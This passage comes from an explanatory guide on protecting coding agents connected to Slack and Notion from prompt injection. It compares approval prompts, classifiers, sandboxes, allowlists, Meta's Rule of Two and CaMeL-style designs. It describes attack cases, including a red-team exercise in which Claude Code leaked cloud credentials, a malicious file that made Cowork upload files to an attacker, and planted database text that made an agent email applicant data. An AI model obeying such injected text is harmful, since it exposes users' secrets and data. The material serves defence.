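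A study that Anthropic commissioned is better evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own code and may have been less careful.

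Auto mode, which Anthropic made the default on several paid plans in August 2026, gives these decisions to a classifier. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Willison accepts that this is better than constant approval requests, but points out that 11% still got through.

The evidence on prompt injection is harder to interpret. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, made 720 injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But the success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% even without the added safeguards, so auto mode had little room to improve it. Automated review had a clearer benefit for Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, where it reduced the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

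People consider some approval requests more carefully than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, but only 3% of individual permission requests. A host could therefore ask for approval less often and for larger decisions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the resource it touches and the destination, because they learn little from the name of a familiar service. For example, a request to post in a channel that a customer can read deserves more thought than a request to "use Slack".

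OpenAI also warns that approval before sending doesn't undo the reading of sensitive data, which may still leak through another permitted action.

### Sandboxes and credentials kept outside

A sandbox restricts what commands can reach, regardless of the model's output. On Linux, Claude Code can use the program bubblewrap for this. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* describes a configuration that gives commands access only to listed folders, so a credentials file elsewhere appears not to exist. Anthropic describes a looser default that allows reading, limits writing to the project folder and blocks the network. Developers who want to hide files must configure that separately.

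The sandbox also makes work less tedious. Anthropic reports 84% fewer permission requests, because the agent can act freely inside the boundary.

A sandbox can't hide what the agent needs for its work. In the running example, the database password is in the repository, so the agent can still read it. The developer could move the password out and give the agent a test database with invented data.

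Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a proxy for GitHub that runs outside the sandbox and holds the real access token. The agent gets a limited credential that only the proxy accepts. The proxy checks each request, for example that the agent is pushing only to the permitted branch, and then adds the real token. An agent fooled by an injected prompt could still push malicious code to that branch, but it couldn't steal the token.

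A sandbox does not contain programs that run outside it. Claude Cowork runs the agent's code in a virtual machine, but local MCP servers run directly on the user's computer. Anthropic moved them there partly because some need to reach other programs on the computer, and administrators decide which servers to allow. Protections can also take effect too late. Three flaws reported between mid-2025 and January 2026 allowed a project's code to run in Claude Code before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed them by applying project settings only after the user agrees.

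According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, stronger isolation takes more upkeep because someone has to configure each new capability. Isolation can also hide the agent from the company's security software. Cowork's virtual machine does this, and administrators get exported logs afterwards instead of live monitoring.

### Egress control

Egress control usually relies on an allowlist. A proxy forwards requests to approved addresses and blocks all others. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) found that restricting destinations held up better than relying on the model to recognise an attack.

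An allowlist also works when the harmful instruction comes from the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a harmful prompt. The agent sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The prompt appeared to come from the agent's own user, so there was little to mark it as an attack. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network access could have stopped the leak.

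An approved address can still receive stolen data. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers, so they were on its allowlist. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could make the agent upload other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the upload through because it checked only the destination. Anthropic's new proxy also checks that each request uses the session's own credential.

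Anthropic now treats each allowlist entry as permission to use every function available at that address. Developers should apply the same reasoning to code-hosting sites, where anyone can open an account and receive files.

An allowlist on the developer's computer does not block requests that other computers make. Slack's servers, for example, fetch link previews. The MCP server that Embrace The Red tested leaked data this way, even though it posted in only one private channel.

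ChatGPT has an optional egress control called Lockdown Mode. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the mode limits web browsing to stored copies of pages and turns off agent mode and the deep research tool. Willison (2026) welcomes it because its restrictions don't depend on an AI system's judgement, but infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't protect robustly against a determined attacker. Lockdown Mode doesn't change network access in Codex, which developers have to restrict separately.

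OpenAI's advice for administrators using Lockdown Mode is useful for Slack and Notion. OpenAI discourages allowing write actions, even in trusted apps, unless the administrator can confirm that an attacker won't see the result. It considers read actions in trusted apps a lower risk, though they can supply data that leaks through another channel.

An allowlist also blocks legitimate sites. A developer who wants to try a new library may have to wait for someone to approve its documentation site, and each approval gives an injected agent another address to use.

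### Meta's Rule of Two

A company can also divide work so that no single agent has every ability an attacker needs. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives a simple test, based on Willison's lethal trifecta and a similar rule for the Chromium browser. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
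- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously. It needs a person's approval or another reliable check.

Property C is broader than outward communication in the lethal trifecta, because it also covers actions such as deleting a page or changing code. A coding agent nearly always has this property, so under the rule an unsupervised one must avoid either untrusted text or private data.

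Meta gives an example of each pair:

| Properties | Example | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's private details | The user confirms every action, and the agent opens only addresses from trusted sources |
| A and C | A research assistant that browses websites and fills in forms | It runs in a sandbox without saved logins and gets little private information |
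| B and C | An internal coding agent that can change production systems | A filter checks the authorship of everything the agent reads, and people can correct its mistakes |

The internal coding agent is closest to the running example. Its filter is better suited to a repository, where the company knows who wrote each change, than to Notion.

An agent can change which two properties it has during a session. For instance, it can browse the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. It can't safely regain that ability in the same session, because its context now contains both text from the web and private data.

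Meta says the rule does not provide enough protection. A user may approve a warning without reading it, and an injected agent with only two properties can still give a wrong answer. The rule also covers only one session at a time, so if a developer copies a summary from one session into another, a planted instruction may go with it.

Using separate agents creates the same problem. Anthropic notes that a subagent can read untrusted text and return only structured facts, but that this backfires if the main agent trusts the subagent's answer more than ordinary tool output.

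### How CaMeL separates planning from data

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) enforces this separation within a single task. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published it in 2025, building on Willison's earlier idea of using two language models. A privileged model plans the work, and a quarantined model reads untrusted text.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the design with a task that resembles ordinary Slack work. The agent has to find Bob's email address in a channel and send him a message about a meeting.

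1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The plan is to read the channel, extract Bob's address and send the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the channel's messages in a variable that the privileged model never sees.
3. The quarantined model reads the messages and returns an email address. It has no tools, so it can't send anything.
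4. The interpreter labels the address with its source and with who may read it. Values derived from the address carry its history with them.
5. Before sending the message, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's security policies and allows or refuses the call.

An instruction planted in the channel can't add a step, because the plan already exists. It could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. A policy can use the labels to block the message in that case, by forbidding sends to any address that came from an untrusted source.

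That policy would also refuse Bob's real address if it came from the channel. The user would have to supply the address or approve an exception, so a strict policy brings back some of the interruptions that confirmation causes.

Planted text can also influence which branch of the plan the interpreter follows. If the plan is to notify a manager when a message is urgent, an outsider can trigger the notification by writing a message that seems urgent. However, the outsider can trigger only actions that the plan already contains.

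### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Later tests by other researchers show that CaMeL stops most or all attacks but also prevents the agent from finishing many legitimate tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) compares an adapted version of CaMeL with a newer defence, also called SecureClaw, on AgentDojo:

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed during an attack |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 29 of 97 (30%) | 195 of 629 (31%) |
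| SecureClaw | 59 of 97 (61%) | 356 of 629 (57%) |

CaMeL had the best security result in the comparison, with none of the 629 attacks succeeding against it. SecureClaw keeps the usual loop in which the model sees each result before choosing its next step, which may explain why it completes more tasks.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models on 112 professional tasks, in a system where a coordinating agent delegates work to four specialised ones. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They turned off CaMeL's security policies for these tests, so strict policies could reduce the share further.

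Planning in advance is harder when the agent can't predict what it will find. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that plans for operating a computer averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches on AgentDojo. Debugging is similarly hard to plan because each test result can change what the developer needs next.

The export feature presents a more basic problem because its requirements are in the Notion page, which CaMeL's privileged model can't read. The quarantined model could read the page and write the code, but that code would be untrusted data, and testing it would mean running it. CaMeL is therefore better suited to tasks whose steps are clear from the user's request than to tasks like "build what this page describes".

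### Successors to CaMeL in 2026

Newer designs try to reduce these drawbacks or close gaps in CaMeL. *CaMeLoT* adds a check between planning and execution. It maps every possible sequence of steps in the plan and tests them against the company's rules, such as requiring approval before the agent disconnects a computer. If a sequence breaks a rule, the privileged model gets a description of the problem and can repair the plan before any tool runs. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

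GAAP, the system in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026), lets the agent plan in several stages. On AgentDojo it completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent, while CaMeL completed fewer. The paper also cites a result of 0% for CaMeL on AgentDyn, another set of agent tasks. However, the researchers assumed that the user approved every disclosure of data. In practice, GAAP's protection would depend partly on how carefully users read the approval requests.

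Peters-Gill and colleagues studied several CaMeL agents working together. In their demonstration, one agent read a database of job applicants and another sent a summary to a colleague on Slack. An instruction planted in the database could not affect the first agent's plan. But the coordinating agent included the database text in its request to the second agent, which treated the request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

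Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately. The interpreter refuses any instruction that contains text derived from a tool's output. They ran 949 attack cases on each of five models:

| Protection | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

Multi-CaMeL reduced task completion by another 3.2 percentage points on average in the test with professional tasks. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without protection, so the attack result is limited evidence that multi-CaMeL works. The researchers caution that stronger attacks than those in the benchmark might succeed against the model. Multi-CaMeL's design is stronger evidence, because it blocks the route that every remaining attack on individual CaMeL agents had used.

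### Guidance from the NSA, Slack and Notion

The NSA guidance of May 2026 covers MCP security in general, so only some of its recommendations help against planted text.

| Recommendation | What the NSA advises | Effect on a planted instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Supported software | Choose maintained MCP projects, review their code and run servers locally where possible | None if an honest server returns the text |
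| Trust zones | Separate tools for public data from tools for sensitive data, and check what passes between them | Can keep the text away from agents with private data |
| Outgoing proxy | Allow only specific addresses and access methods, or use software that detects data leaks | Blocks leaks to other addresses |
| Parameter checks | Check every input's format, range and context, and restrict inputs of unclear origin | Catches malformed inputs, but a message containing a password can have a valid format |
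| Sandboxing | Use the operating system's controls to deny access to unneeded files and networks | Limits what commands can reach |
| Signed messages | Add signatures, expiry times and protection against repeated messages | None, because the message comes from the real server |
| Untrusted outputs | Inspect every tool's output before another component uses it | Catches some instructions |
| Logging | Record tool calls and connect the records to existing security monitoring | Helps with detection and investigation |
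| Inventory and updates | List all agents, tools and versions, and follow reports of new flaws | Closes known flaws in the software |
| Network scans | Look for unapproved, outdated or unprotected MCP servers | Finds connections that nobody has reviewed |

Trust zones and the outgoing proxy are the most useful measures in the running example, because they still work even if the model follows the injected instruction. The NSA cautions that security proxies designed for MCP are still at an early stage.

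Notion's local server is no longer actively maintained, so the advice to run maintained software locally is hard to follow for Notion. A local server also isn't necessarily safer, since it may run outside the agent's sandbox.

Slack says that its own assistant, Slackbot, has only read-only tools in its first release as an MCP client, and that tools for writing and deleting will require confirmation for each action. These limits don't apply to Claude Code or Codex when they connect to Slack's server.

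Notion likewise gives its most detailed advice for its own custom agents. It recommends a separate agent for each purpose, with access to as few pages as possible and no editing rights unless the work requires them. It advises users to remove unnecessary tools after adding a connection and to turn on confirmation for any tool that isn't read-only. It also suggests larger models for untrusted content, because it considers smaller ones easier to mislead. A developer can follow most of this advice with a coding agent, but has to set the limits in the host or through a restricted Notion account.

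### The developer's setup, reworked

The developer's original setup had four places where outsiders could write and five exits, which made 20 possible paths for stolen data. Suppose the developer now makes these changes:

- **Read-only Notion:** the agent connects through an account that can view pages but not edit them.
- **Drafts in place of Slack posts:** the agent loses every permission to write in Slack. Slack's server has a separate drafting tool, and the developer posts the finished text.
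- **No link previews:** the developer removes links from drafts before posting, because a preview of a link that the agent wrote could still leak data.
- **An address allowlist:** shell commands and the web fetch tool can contact only approved addresses.
- **Separate sessions:** a reading session can open Slack and Notion, including linked emails, but has no shell or fetch tool. A coding session has the repository, the shell and the fetch tool, but no connection to Slack or Notion.

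The table adds the changes one after another.

| Change | What it closes | Places × exits | Paths left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original setup | Nothing | 4 × 5 | 20 |
| Read-only Notion | Edits to shared pages | 4 × 4 | 16 |
| Drafts without links | Slack messages and link previews | 4 × 2 | 8 |
| Address allowlist | Unapproved addresses, but no complete path | 4 × 2 | 8 |
| Separate sessions | Direct paths from Slack, Notion and emails | 1 × 2 | 2 |

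The two remaining paths lead from outsiders' code or documentation to the fetch tool and the shell, which can now reach only approved addresses. Moving the database password out of the repository would reduce what an attacker could gain through these paths.

The reading session satisfies Meta's rule because it handles untrusted text and private data but can't change or send anything. The coding session still has all three properties if the repository contains outsiders' text, so the developer has to supervise it or filter that text by author.

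Information also still passes through the developer, who gives the reading session's summary to the coding session and posts the Slack drafts. Either could contain something planted. Checking one summary is more manageable than checking dozens of permission requests, but it takes time, and other parts of the work become slower too:

| Task | Original setup | Reworked setup |
|---|---|---|
| Start a feature | The agent reads the Notion page and writes the code | The developer checks a summary and passes it on |
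| Settle a question while coding | The agent searches Slack | The developer returns to the reading session |
| Announce that the feature is ready | The agent posts in Slack | The developer reviews and posts a draft |
| Update the Notion page | The agent edits it | The developer edits it |
| Use a new library | The agent downloads it | Someone may have to approve an address first |

None of these changes would stop a harmful requirement that the developer overlooks in the summary, because the coding session would receive it as the developer's own request. In OpenAI's example of a well-restricted coding agent, the agent can propose a change but can't merge it. A reviewer who compares the change with the feature's original purpose then has another chance to notice the requirement.
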